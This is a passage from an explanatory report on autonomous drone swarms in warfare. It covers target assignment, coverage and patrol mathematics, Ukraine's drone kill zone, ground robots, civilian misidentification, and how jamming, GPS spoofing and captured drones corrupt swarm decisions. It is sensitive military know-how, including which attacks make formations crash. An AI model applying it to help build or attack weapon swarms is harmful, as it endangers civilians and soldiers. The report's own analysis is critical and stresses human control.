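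The main results also have limits. The aircraft were points moving in two dimensions with perfect sensors. The simulation paused while the models answered and counted each answer as a tenth of a second. The weaker model actually took a median of 2 seconds and the stronger one 5.7. In 5.7 seconds, an intruder flying at 20 metres a second covers 114 metres, more than the radius of the defended region. The time limit also inflates all three teams' results, because 113 of the 161 intruders still alive when four-intruder episodes ended were closing on the region. Ullah and colleagues describe the system as a benchmark for coordination and do not claim that it represents a deployed defence.

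### The Swarm Challenge and the value of numbers

In April 2017 students from the three US military academies tested some of the same choices with real aircraft, flying swarms against each other over Camp Roberts in California in a competition organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Live-Fly Competition Begins* (2017), each side could field up to 25 small drones in a block of airspace 500 metres across. Teams scored by hitting opponents with simulated weapons, landing on the other side's inflatable "flag", and launching many drones quickly and keeping them in the air. The Navy team beat both rivals, according to DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge*.

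One of the tactics, "Greedy Shooter", was the uncoordinated rule from the start of this section, in which each drone went for the nearest enemy and several might pick the same one. Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017) reports that it succeeded 50 per cent of the time in simulation. Another tactic let the drones negotiate their targets without a leader. Each drone in the competition had information about all the others, which Georgia Tech's researchers did not expect in real combat, and the event still strained the wireless networks. The final result is weak evidence of which targeting rule was better, because launching quickly also earned points and gave a team an advantage in the air.

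Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) based a simulation on the challenge in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*. They report that in the exercise, assigning targets across the whole swarm worked better than letting each drone take the nearest, but flying enough trials to measure how numbers, speed and range trade off would have cost too much. In their simulation, the attackers scatter at random speeds and the defenders must reach every one. At each moment, the software ranks the attackers by how far they have got, assigns the closest defender to the one furthest along, then assigns the closest remaining defender to the next, and so on. This is again a greedy assignment, but it starts with the most urgent target.

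While attackers are few, adding more hardly prolongs the chase, because idle or nearby defenders absorb them. Doubling their number lengthens it by about 19 per cent on the study's fitted curve. Beyond a certain point, doubling the attackers doubles the time. Clark and colleagues call the number of attackers at that point the defenders' effective size, and fit it with

N_eff = N^(3/2) × (R/d) × e^(4v/5) × e^(τV/8d)

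where N is the number of defenders, R the range of their weapons, v their top speed divided by that of the attackers, τ the time they need to accelerate, V the attackers' top speed and d a fixed length. Doubling the defenders multiplies the effective size by 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. Doubling their speed from the slowest to the fastest value tested has nearly the same effect, at about 2.7. The formula also gives a larger effective size to defenders that accelerate more slowly, so it can't be a plain measure of fighting strength.

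The power of 3/2 suggests that a coordinated group gains more than proportionally from extra members, but this result is specific to the chase. In the study's simulated head-on battle, the number of defenders needed grew in proportion to the number of attackers. Clark and colleagues do not claim a universal law, and they suggest that the difference may arise because the two sides in the chase have different aims.

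In a third simulation, underwater vehicles each searched one strip of an area, and some were lost on the way. If neighbours could communicate at the edges of their strips, the survivors took over a lost vehicle's share of the search and brought back the data it had already passed on. Groups that couldn't communicate needed roughly ten times the effective size of those that could to cover 80 per cent of the area. Effective size combines the number of vehicles with their speed, sensor range and rate of loss.

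Better planning may also reduce the number of defenders needed. In one simulated chase, the standard rule used all ten defenders, while software that planned every path together caught the same attackers with five. Over many runs, eight times as many attackers required about twice as many defenders with joint planning and about four times as many under the standard rule. Clark and colleagues call this preliminary, and the comparison is uneven because the standard rule was designed to finish quickly and the planner to minimize the total distance flown. The planner may be too slow to use during an engagement. The standard rule requires every defender to have either perfect communication or complete knowledge of the scene, and the simulations of the chase included no lost or delayed messages.

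## How a swarm could control an area

Controlling an area can mean watching it, denying it to an enemy, or occupying and governing it. Watching means noticing most of what enters the area or moves inside it. Denial means making the area too dangerous for an enemy to use, which a force can do without being there itself. Occupation means staying in the area, keeping rivals out and running daily life, which includes searching houses, directing traffic, settling disputes and getting water to people who have none. The Hague Regulations of 1907 treat territory as occupied only when a hostile army actually exercises authority there, and they oblige that army to restore public order.

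Monitoring a large area for drones can be cheap. Ukraine's Zvook network of microphones recognises drones by their sound across roughly 20,000 square kilometres, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). CSIS is a Washington think tank. A station costs around $500 and can detect a drone up to 4.8 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers 72 square kilometres, so about 280 stations, costing $140,000, would be enough if the circles didn't overlap. They have to overlap, but even several times that sum is small for a military system. The microphones can only detect drones, so denying the area to intruders also takes a weapon that can reach any point in the area before an intruder has left it.

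### How machines spread out

Coverage control is a standard method for spreading robots over an area without a central planner. Jorge Cortés and colleagues set it out in 2004. Each robot repeats four steps:

1. It finds its cell, which is all the points that are nearer to it than to any other robot. For this it needs only the positions of its neighbours.
2. It calculates the centre of the cell, giving more weight to points that matter more, such as a bridge.
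3. It moves towards that weighted centre.
4. It recalculates its cell, because its neighbours have moved too.

These moves reduce the total

H = Σ ∫ |q − p_i|² φ(q) dq

where p_i is the position of robot i, q is a point in its cell, and φ(q) is the importance of that point. The integral runs over the robot's cell and the sum over all the robots. H is small when every important point has a robot close by.

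Suppose three drones start bunched at one end of a 12-kilometre road, all of it equally important, and each flies all the way to the centre of its cell in every round:

| Round | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km |
| 1 | 0.75 km | 2 km | 7.25 km |
| 2 | 0.69 km | 3 km | 8.31 km |
| 3 | 0.92 km | 3.75 km | 8.83 km |
| Many | 2 km | 6 km | 10 km |

In the final arrangement, no point on the road is more than 2 kilometres from a drone. If drone B then crashes, the middle of the road is 4 kilometres from the nearest drone. A and C each take over half of B's cell and move to the 3- and 9-kilometre marks, which reduces the greatest distance to 3 kilometres. They make this adjustment by following the same four steps, so nobody has to order it.

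The robots can settle into an arrangement that no small move would improve, even though a better one exists. Somebody also has to choose the weights. If the software adds weight around every object labelled hostile, a false label draws drones towards a harmless object and leaves fewer to cover the rest of the area.

### Stopping an intruder at the boundary

Coverage control takes no account of an opponent who reacts. Perimeter-defence games do, and they descend from work on pursuit that the American mathematician Rufus Isaacs published in 1965. In the simplest version, a defender moves along a straight boundary at speed v, and an intruder approaches at a lower speed u. The defender first sees the intruder at a distance y from the boundary. It can reach every possible crossing point in time if it starts, measured along the boundary, no further than

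x = y × √((v/u)² − 1)

from the point nearest the intruder. A defender that is 25 per cent faster can guard 0.75y on either side. If it sees intruders 1 kilometre out, it guards 1.5 kilometres of boundary, and a 20-kilometre perimeter needs 14 defenders. Seeing them 2 kilometres out cuts the number to seven. If both sides are equally fast, x is zero, because an intruder with any lead along the boundary can slant away from the defender and cross first.

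Two neighbouring defenders closing in from both sides can stop an intruder that neither could stop alone. With the same speeds and 1 kilometre of warning, defenders can be up to 2.5 kilometres apart, so eight are enough for the perimeter, but each intruder then takes two defenders to stop.

For larger groups, Daigo Shishika and Vijay Kumar broke the game into small contests of this kind and matched defenders with the intruders they could beat. This is the assignment problem again, and even a perfect assignment fails if two intruders arrive where only one defender can reach them. In the auction experiment, too, four defenders let far more intruders through when facing four intruders than when facing two. The basic theory also assumes that everything approaching is an intruder.

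### A patrol and its gaps

A force with too few machines to watch everything at once can send them round in a patrol. If N units fly in the same direction round a loop of length L at speed v, evenly spaced, the time between passes over any point is

T = L / (N × v)

Ten drones evenly spaced around a 20-kilometre loop are 2 kilometres apart, and at 10 metres a second one passes each point every 200 seconds. If three adjacent drones crash, they leave a gap of four spacings, or 8 kilometres, so points on the loop go 800 seconds without a drone passing when the gap reaches them. Once the seven remaining drones have spaced themselves evenly again, one passes each point about every 286 seconds.

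To re-space, the drones at the two ends of the surviving chain have to shift about 2.6 kilometres relative to the patrol's normal movement. This takes about 21 minutes if each can fly 2 metres a second faster or slower than usual.

The risk from a gap between drones depends on how long an intruder needs to cross. Suppose a person takes 200 seconds to walk across the strip that the cameras cover. With ten drones, one always passes in that time. With seven, a person who sets out at a random moment has a 30 per cent chance of crossing unseen, whether or not the drones re-space themselves. Re-spacing does close the long gap, in which a slow group needing ten minutes could have crossed. But an opponent who can hear the drones can time every crossing to fit within a 286-second gap.

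Ten drones in the air also means many more than ten in all, because each one has to fly to the loop, fly back and recharge. The total is

N × (flight time + time on the ground) / (flight time − travel time)

with travel time covering both directions. For drones that can fly for 30 minutes, keeping ten on the loop requires:

| Distance from base to loop | Patrol time per flight | Total with 6 minutes on the ground | Total with 30 minutes on the ground |
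|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 km | 24 minutes | 15 | 25 |
| 6 km | 10 minutes | 36 | 60 |
| 8.4 km | 2 minutes | 180 | 300 |

Swapping batteries instead of recharging them greatly reduces the number of drones needed. Moving the base closer to the patrol area reduces it further, but also brings the base closer to the enemy. Even from the nearest base, patrolling a loop around a small town day and night takes 600 flights a day. If one flight in twenty ends with a lost drone, the force needs 30 new drones every day.

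### Groups that repair their own coverage

Between 2000 and 2003, DARPA funded the self-healing minefield, an early attempt to build a weapon that closed its own gaps. Its anti-tank mines communicated by radio and could hop. When an enemy cleared a lane, the remaining mines detected the breach and calculated a response, and some of them hopped into the lane. This was meant to replace the anti-personnel mines that armies lay to stop soldiers from clearing anti-tank mines by hand. About 100 units took part in the final demonstration, but the United States never fielded the system. The ability to hop also does not help a mine distinguish friendly vehicles from enemy ones.

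*Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, by Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026), describes a related result on a much smaller scale. Three palm-sized quadcopters circled a small rover that a person steered by remote control. Without exchanging messages, each drone adjusted its speed to even out its distances round the circle from the drones ahead and behind. As the rover moved, the circle stretched ahead of it so that the drones wouldn't fall behind. When a fourth drone came within the detection radius of 3.5 metres, the three left the rover and circled the intruder. When the intruder came within 1 metre of the rover, about 44 seconds after the attack began, they closed in together.

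While circling the rover, the drones estimated its position to within about 3 centimetres. They kept their spacing much less accurately, with the angle between neighbours varying from 60 to 180 degrees instead of staying at 120. The three average angles that Silveria and colleagues report may be unreliable, because they add up to 394 degrees and the gaps round a circle must add up to 360.

The test conditions were easy. A motion-capture system in the room supplied the positions, to which the researchers added artificial noise, and nothing blocked a drone's view. There was only one attacker, and the rover's top speed was 0.36 metres a second, slower than a slow walk. Silveria and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the spacing rule still works after a drone drops out, but no drone dropped out in these trials. The defenders treated any object that crossed the 1-metre line as a threat without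 trying to identify it, so they would have responded the same way to a friendly drone.

### The drone-covered zone in Ukraine

Drones already deny a large area along the front in Ukraine, which is more than 700 miles (about 1,130 kilometres) long. Soldiers call it the kill zone. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) describes a band roughly 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) wide. A Ukrainian military spokesman quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *No tanks, lone soldiers* put its reach at 20 kilometres. The Ukrainian commentator Dmitry Snegirev gives 20 to more than 40 kilometres, and forecasts up to 100 kilometres for 2027, in a Russian-language opinion article, *Килл-зона до 100 километров и роботизация* ("A kill zone of up to 100 kilometres, and robotisation"). The estimates probably differ partly because the zone has no edge, as the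 danger falls with distance from the drone crews.

Almost any movement inside it can attract an attack. An officer of Ukraine's 59th brigade told NPR about a group that would need four hours to walk one kilometre because the soldiers hid each time they heard a drone. Night made the walk harder because thermal cameras pick out warm bodies. Vehicles can hardly get near the front. In many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile, mostly underground in groups of two to four. Their main job is to report Russian movement to drone operators further back. Very few people can therefore keep a large force from massing.

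Soldiers can still get through the zone. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian troops now attack in groups of a few soldiers, or one at a time, and that those who get through hide and wait for others. Russia now rarely uses tanks in assaults, but still sends them when rain or fog grounds Ukrainian drones, or when it can provide "mass drone support" of its own.

Denial on this scale also uses up machines very quickly. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, says the country will make 10 million drones in 2026. If all of them went to the front, each kilometre would get about 24 a day.

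This is evidence of what massed drones can do, but only weak evidence about swarms. People pilot most of the drones individually, and Russian artillery and mines add to the danger on Ukraine's side. The Decoder reports that CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself. A product called Pasika is closer to a swarm that denies an area. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, its drones fly themselves to a set place and orbit there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator tells them to strike targets he has identified. One Ukrainian operator said it was highly effective at stopping massed assaults that came too fast for individual drones. That is one user's opinion, but the mechanism is plausible because drones already overhead don't lose time flying to the fight.

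### Ground robots that take and hold positions

Drones in the air can't sit in a trench for a month. Ground robots might, and Ukrainian units have made striking claims for them:

| Reported event | What supports it |
|---|---|
| An attack by robots and drones alone near Lyptsi, December 2024 | CSIS describes it, with ground robots under manual remote control |
| A Russian position captured without infantry, summer 2025 | The Ukrainian brigade and Zelensky; CNN found the claim of a "first" hard to corroborate |
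| One armed robot holding off a Russian advance for 45 days, 2025 | The Ukrainian corps's own statement |
| An assault by 28 robots near Lyman, late October 2026 | Russian sources only, with number and outcome unconfirmed |

TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*, drawing on the AFP news agency, gives the brigade's account of the capture. Two infantry assaults on the position had failed and caused deaths. The brigade then sent four remotely controlled vehicles, each carrying more than 60 pounds of explosives. The first blew up the entrance. The second stopped outside the bunker, and the soldiers inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering. The unit says it has carried out more than 100 robot attacks since, and that Russian troops sometimes left their positions because they mistook the robots for an infantry assault.

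The 45-day claim is the closest example of a robot holding ground. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report, add that the robot needed light maintenance and a recharge every two days. That makes about 22 recharges, so somebody or something had to reach it repeatedly. The robot replaced the soldier behind the gun but depended on others for everything else. Robert Tollast, the RUSI researcher, told CNN that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry.

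*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a more limited success north of Dobropillya, where five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied some small buildings. Operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying machine guns. This retook the buildings only in the sense that it cleared them of enemy soldiers.

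Russian channels claimed that reconnaissance spotted the vehicles in the reported 28-robot assault and that drones destroyed them. According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), the Ukrainian command had confirmed nothing by 6 November. The article has firmer evidence of what ground robots mostly do, reporting that Ukraine's defence ministry had recorded nearly 168,000 supply and evacuation missions. Carrying water and ammunition forward may do more to hold ground than storming a bunker, because the soldiers in the dugouts can't stay without supplies.

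### Whether swarms favour the defender or the attacker

In *Achieving Breakthrough*, Dougherty (2026) compares today's problem with 1914, when European armies built for movement dug in within months. If the comparison holds, massed robots favour the side already in place.

*Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a study by the Center for a New American Security, recommends that Taiwan use explosive drone boats, underwater drones and anti-ship missiles to keep Chinese ships from reaching the shore. Its precedent is the Black Sea, where Ukraine used drone boats and missiles to keep Russia's navy out of parts of the sea. This approach suits a strait because nobody lives there and an invader has to cross it in ships that are large and slow compared with drones.

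In an earlier RAND wargame, 500 networked drones watched 10,000 square kilometres of the strait, one for every 20 square kilometres. They guided missiles that sank or disabled more than 70 per cent of the Chinese fleet. The smaller of the two types of drone could loiter for 5.6 hours, so keeping 500 of that type on station for a day would take about 2,100 launches. Bolen (2025) recounts the game in *Achtung-Swarm!* and notes that the drones were protected from jamming by flying high, and that jammers would have more success against drones flying low or over land.

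CNAS concludes that drones alone would not win a war over Taiwan, and that China was then better placed to use them because it had a larger and more varied fleet and far shorter distances to cover. The study predates the large American purchases of 2026, so its count of the two arsenals is out of date, but China still has far shorter distances to cover.

Benjamin Jensen of CSIS argues in *The Art of Swarming* (2026) that swarms can make offensives viable again when a clear operational concept guides them. He accepts that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to concentrate forces. He applies the idea to Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics. Jensen has long favoured swarming, and called himself "a shameless swarming enthusiast" in *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative* (2023).

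Bolen, a US Army major, proposes an attacking force built from regiments of 1,012 uncrewed aircraft, each with separate groups for reconnaissance, jamming, communications and attack. Nine regiments would form a corps of about 9,100 aircraft. They would raid headquarters and supply depots far behind the front, overwhelm air defences, or stay in the air around a landing zone as an "aerial minefield" to protect troops who had just arrived. Bolen says that these groups "do not achieve decisive results on their own" but would open the way for forces made up mostly of people. He also admits that the aircraft do not yet have the endurance, control software and friend-or-foe identification that the plan requires.

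Bolen's best historical example supports his modest claim. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, according to Bolen, Azerbaijan marked out zones where drones could attack without further approval, and used them to pin down Armenian forces throughout the depth of their defences. Soldiers then took the city of Shusha. Thick fog grounded the drones for two days of the 44-day war.

The war in Ukraine provides some support for both views. Russian tanks still enter the kill zone when enough Russian drones accompany them, which fits Jensen's view that drones can reopen a path for an attack. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps also used ground robots and jamming in an operation near Lyman that, according to its commander, regained 277 square kilometres by October 2026. That area equals a square less than 17 kilometres on a side, and the accounts don't show how much of the gain was due to the robots. Most of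 the front has barely moved in four years while both sides have used growing numbers of drones, which fits the opposing view.

The hardest objection for either camp is that denying an area to others is not the same as controlling it after the fighting. Both sides can deny the same ground at once, leaving a belt that neither controls. To hold a town, somebody has to find soldiers hiding in cellars, decide whether a man at a checkpoint is a civilian, and keep the water running. Robots can help search the cellars and perhaps carry supplies for the waterworks, but the Ukrainian record contains no example of them doing anything close to governing. This hardly matters over open water or an empty airfield, so the case for swarms is strongest in uninhabited places.

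### Civilians and friendly troops inside the zone

A swarm that denies an area can mislabel a person on every pass for as long as the denial lasts, rather than just once as in a single attack. Under the ten-drone patrol, a camera passes over a person living beside the loop 432 times a day. If the software wrongly flags a civilian once in 1,000 passes, and the errors are independent, that person has a 35 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a day.

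Real errors cluster, as they do in successive video frames. The swarm would therefore falsely flag fewer people than if the errors were independent, but it would flag those people repeatedly. Someone whose tools or walking frame did not appear in the training images could be in danger every day.

This gets worse for those who stay as the area empties. Once most civilians have left, a larger share of the remaining people are soldiers, and operators or software come to treat movement as a sign of an enemy. Where half the people are hostile, 90 per cent of those flagged by the classifier described earlier are enemies. The other 10 per cent are people who couldn't leave, or who came back for a parent or livestock.

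Accurate identification doesn't protect civilians from an operator who wants to kill them. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone units had deliberately attacked civilians around Kherson. The pilots could see their targets on video.

Without a clear front line, friendly troops are more likely to be mistaken for the enemy. Ukrainian soldiers are stationed in groups of two or four, hundreds of metres apart, and equally small groups of Russians slip between them. A person's location is therefore a poor guide to which side they are on, and their behaviour may be a worse one, since everyone hides from drones, including their own side's.

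Bolen wants forces to be able to fire without clearance into zones that only machines occupy, so his plan depends on keeping people out. A friendly pilot who ejects over such a zone or a patrol that strays into it would be in danger, because the machines would receive no signal that people had entered. Bolen writes that identification systems must improve before these zones cover populated areas or lie close to friendly forces. How large a zone may be and how long it may stay active are also legal questions.

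Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the Ukrainian robot unit that claims the first capture, told Kottasová and colleagues that a human must always make the final decision. He asked how anyone could be certain that an AI would tell friends from enemies. His own operation supports this doubt. The two Russians in the bunker survived because a person watching the robot's camera could read a message on a piece of cardboard.

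## What jamming, capture and false reports do to a swarm

The machines in a swarm can share labels, divide targets and cover an area only if they receive one another's messages and the messages are true. An enemy can block the messages, mislead a drone about its own position, or capture a drone and send false reports from it. Hills, faulty sensors and software errors can have the same effects without enemy action. Each problem causes a different kind of error in the swarm's information, so a defence against one often does not protect against the others.

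### Lost messages and divided swarms

A jammer transmits on the frequencies a drone's radio uses, so the receiver can't pick out the real signal. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, report that jamming the control link forces a remotely piloted drone to return to its base or crash. They also report that, to get around jamming, some radios hop between frequencies, some drones steer themselves through the last part of an attack, and some receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, which works only over short distances and can tangle in vegetation. Jammers also have a short range, and their transmissions reveal their location.

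A short-range jammer may cut only some of a swarm's links. A mesh network can then route messages around the gap, but if no route is left, the swarm splits into groups that cannot reach one another. Each group can either wait until it reaches the others again, which avoids conflicting decisions but leaves the work undone, or carry on with the last information it received, which may already be wrong. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that once a network has split, no design can guarantee both consistent data and an answer to every request, a result known as the CAP theorem.

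A drone can't reliably detect a split, because a silent neighbour may have crashed or flown out of range, or may just be slow to reply. *The BG-simulation for Byzantine Mobile Robots* (2011) restates a well-known proof that if machines can be arbitrarily slow, no procedure can guarantee agreement when even one of them might crash. In practice, engineers set a time limit and treat any unit that exceeds it as lost. If the limit is too short, a brief burst of interference breaks up a working group, but a limit that is too long keeps the whole group waiting for drones that have crashed.

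### A patrol that half the swarm doesn't know about

In a hypothetical case, twelve drones are guarding a valley where headquarters has authorised attacks because no friendly troops are there. At 10:00 a jammer splits them into two groups of six, and only the western group can still communicate with headquarters. At 10:05 headquarters reports that a friendly patrol of four is entering the valley and withdraws its permission to attack. At 10:07 drones from both groups detect four people with rifles.

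Both groups correctly classify the four as armed soldiers. The images don't show which side the soldiers belong to, so each group's estimate depends on who it expects to find there. If in the past 199 of every 200 armed people in the valley were enemies, the eastern group calculates a 99.5 per cent chance that these four are hostile. That passes the 99 per cent threshold that applies when attacking a friend is 99 times as bad as missing an enemy. The western group's data include the four friends. If it expects about four enemies as well, its estimate is 50 per cent, and it would hold fire even without the new order. The eastern drones attack the patrol, although their sensors and calculations have worked correctly.

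One common safeguard lets a group act only if it contains more than half of the swarm. Two groups can't both have a majority, so they can't make conflicting decisions. After an even split, all twelve drones would stop. But if the jammer had left seven drones in the east and five in the west, the seven would have carried on without the news about the patrol.

A time limit on the permission works better here. Suppose it lapses ten minutes after headquarters last renewed it, and the last renewal reached the eastern group at 10:00. Those drones must stop attacking at 10:10 even if they receive no further messages. They could still attack a patrol they find at 10:07, so headquarters must also keep its soldiers out of the valley until 10:10, plus a margin for clocks that disagree. Data centres use the same technique, called a lease, to stop a disconnected computer from relying on outdated rights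 to shared files. The drawback is that an enemy who jams the link for ten minutes also stops the attacks. A shorter limit would let the patrol enter the valley sooner, but the enemy could then stop the attacks with less jamming.

When the groups meet again, they have to merge their different records of events. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, describe how to do this with a blockchain, a shared record that every member copies and extends in blocks. After a split, the robots keep the longer chain, and entries found only in the shorter one return to a queue until a robot adds them to a later block. A chain's length depends on how much computing a group has done, not on how recent its information is. In the valley, the robots could therefore keep the eastern group's chain and return the notice about the patrol to the queue. It would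 be safer if a notice withdrawing permission took effect as soon as a drone received it, whichever chain the robots keep.

### When a recall or cease-fire order doesn't arrive

A cease-fire order has to reach every drone, which is much harder than reaching most of them. If jamming blocks nine in ten messages to a swarm of twelve drones and headquarters repeats the order 20 times, each drone has a 12 per cent chance of missing all 20. The chance that all twelve receive the order is only about 21 per cent, assuming that the losses are independent and the drones don't relay the order. With 50 repeats, that chance rises to 94 per cent.

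Headquarters also can't be certain which drones have received the order. If seven drones confirm it, the other five may have missed it, or jamming may have blocked their replies. If headquarters asks again, those messages can get lost too. Headquarters may therefore be unable to tell its soldiers that the valley is safe until it has seen the drones land or knows that their batteries are empty.

Designers therefore have to decide before take-off what a drone should do when it loses contact:

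| Fallback | If the drone has missed a cease-fire | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return | It leaves the area, and attacks end if its rules also forbid firing on the way | An enemy can clear the area by jamming, and the drone needs working navigation to get home |
| Hold fire | It stays and watches but does not attack | The enemy can move freely while the jamming lasts |
| Continue | It goes on attacking under an order that no longer applies | Nobody can stop it until contact returns or its battery runs out |

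A drone could combine the three by continuing to watch, refusing to start new attacks, and returning when its battery runs low. Planning for a drone already diving at a target is harder, because it may have only seconds left and has to come down somewhere.

Armed forces have a strong reason to choose "continue". Pettyjohn and Campbell list autonomous guidance in the last part of a flight as a way to overcome jamming. It works because the drone no longer needs the link, but without the link nobody can recall the drone. The risk is much smaller if the drone can only finish a ten-second dive at a vehicle that a person has approved than if it can go on choosing targets for half an hour.

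### One false position

A GPS receiver calculates its position from faint satellite signals. A spoofing transmitter sends stronger imitations of these signals, so the receiver calculates a false position. Civilian GPS signals carry no encryption or authentication that would expose the imitations. A drone can detect when jamming leaves it without a GPS position, but a spoofed position looks normal.

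Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, studied how one drone's false position affects the others. Drones in a flock broadcast their positions, and each one steers to make progress, avoid collisions and stay with the group. If one drone appears to drift away, its neighbours follow to stay in formation, and this can override their steering away from an obstacle. A neighbour then crashes while the drone with the false position flies on, which makes the cause hard to trace.

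The study took place entirely in simulation. Yao and colleagues used fuzzing, a method in which software automatically tries many inputs in search of one that causes a failure. They shifted the GPS position of a single drone by 5 or 10 metres and tested two published control algorithms. The Vicsek algorithm keeps a group aligned on its way to a destination, and its designers have flown it on 30 real drones. The Olfati-Saber algorithm moves drones by virtual forces of attraction and repulsion. Without interference, no mission ended in a collision. The table gives the percentage of missions, out of 100 for each combination, in which the better of the two search tools found a false signal that made another drone crash or get stuck:

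| Algorithm and position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5 metres | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, 10 metres | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 metres | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 metres | 75% | 99% | 100% |

These figures measure how often a weakness existed, not how often an attack would succeed. The software could replay a mission many times, while a real attacker gets one attempt. Yao and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the route, the obstacles and the control algorithm. In one setting with five drones, a guided search found a working attack in 49 per cent of missions, while a random search found one in only 8 per cent.

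Larger swarms did worse, but the starting area stayed the same size, so they were also more crowded. Wider spacing might therefore remove much of the effect. The results don't show which algorithm is safer, because the Vicsek missions had one obstacle and the Olfati-Saber missions had 14. The first search tool found no weakness in Olfati-Saber, but the second found one in most missions, so a swarm may pass such a test only because the search was poor.

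A drone with a false position also reports every object in the wrong place. If the drone's position is 10 metres off, so is that of the truck it has just located, and the fusion software may match the report to an ambulance parked alongside. The same error could make a friendly post just outside an area where attacks are allowed appear to be inside it.

Procedures for reaching agreement don't help against spoofing because, as Yao and colleagues point out, all the drones receive the same false position and already agree on it. Many defences built for single drones ignore errors below 10 metres, because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. Yao and colleagues recommend comparing GPS with other sensors. Neighbouring drones can provide one such check by measuring their distance to the drone by radio. If a neighbour is 30 metres away, a 10-metre GPS error directly towards or away from it produces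 a 10-metre discrepancy between the GPS and radio distances. A sideways error produces a discrepancy of only 1.6 metres (the square root of 30² + 10² is 31.6), so the check needs neighbours in several directions. Backup navigation, such as motion sensors or matching the ground to a map, also helps, but Pettyjohn and Campbell note that it makes drones more expensive.

### False reports from a member

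Spare machines protect a swarm when one unit stops working, but much less when a unit keeps working and misleads the others. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* draws this distinction. Engineers call the second kind of failure a Byzantine fault if the unit may send anything, including different reports to different members. An enemy or a dusty sensor may cause it. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

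Three drones are too few to cope with one that sends false reports if they can't sign their messages. Suppose drones B and C must adopt the label that drone A gives a vehicle. The enemy controls A, which sends "hostile" to B and "neutral" to C. C then tells B that it received "neutral". But B would receive the same messages if A were honest and C were the captured drone. B can't tell the two cases apart, so no rule can give the right result in both. A fourth drone, D, solves the problem because B, C and D can exchange what they heard from A and take the majority.

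In general, reaching agreement despite f faulty units takes n units, where

n ≥ 3f + 1

A swarm of ten units can therefore tolerate three faulty ones, and tolerating four takes thirteen. Signed messages change this, because C can forward A's signed "neutral" to B, which can then detect that A has signed two different labels. Roughgarden (2021) notes in *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* that procedures using signatures can tolerate any number of faulty units if every message arrives. Jamming undermines that condition. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that the limit of 3f + 1 returns, even with signatures, if messages may be late by an unknown amount.

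Robots that have to meet at one point on a line also need a larger group when their timing is less coordinated. To tolerate three faulty robots, a group needs seven in total if all act in step, and ten if only some act at each step, according to formulas in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Convergence in Oblivious Robot Networks* (Bouzid, Potop-Butucaru and Tixeuil, 2009). If the robots share no timing at all, the formula in *Byzantine Convergence in Robots Networks* (2009) gives 16 robots.

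The units in a swarm can all agree on a label that is wrong. *The BG-simulation for Byzantine Mobile Robots* gives the standard definition of agreement, which requires that every working unit decides, that they all choose the same value, and that some unit proposed that value. Ten drones that all mistake a bus for a troop carrier and agree on "troop carrier" meet all three requirements.

### Discarding extreme values

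When the drones share a number instead of a yes-or-no label, plain averaging is very easy to corrupt. Strobel and colleagues note that a single robot that never changes its value will eventually pull all the others to it. Resilient consensus limits this by leaving out the most extreme values. In the usual version, called W-MSR, each robot discards up to F of its neighbours' highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest below it, then averages the rest. Designers set F to the number of faulty neighbours they want to allow for.

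Suppose a drone estimates a 0.20 chance that a vehicle is hostile. Four honest neighbours report 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30, and a captured one reports 1.00. The plain average of all six values is 0.33. With F set to 1, the drone discards 0.10 and 1.00, and the average of the remaining values is about 0.23. If a second captured drone replaces the neighbour that reported 0.30 and also reports 1.00, one false value remains after the discard and the average rises to 0.40.

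The method can't distinguish a false value from a correct but unusual one. If five drones see a military truck from the side and a sixth sees the red cross on its roof from above, the others will discard the sixth drone's estimate because it is the most extreme, even though that drone has the best information.

### Experiments with blockchains

Strobel and colleagues compared plain averaging, W-MSR and a blockchain in a simulation with 20 robots. The robots had to estimate how much of a floor was white, and the correct answer was 75 per cent. Between none and seven of the robots always reported zero. In the blockchain version, every robot ran a program that required a deposit of digital tokens with each report. After 20 reports, the program rejected those too far from the current estimate and divided all the deposits among the robots whose reports it accepted. A robot lost its deposit when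 its report was rejected, so one that kept sending false values had to keep earning new tokens by adding blocks to the chain.

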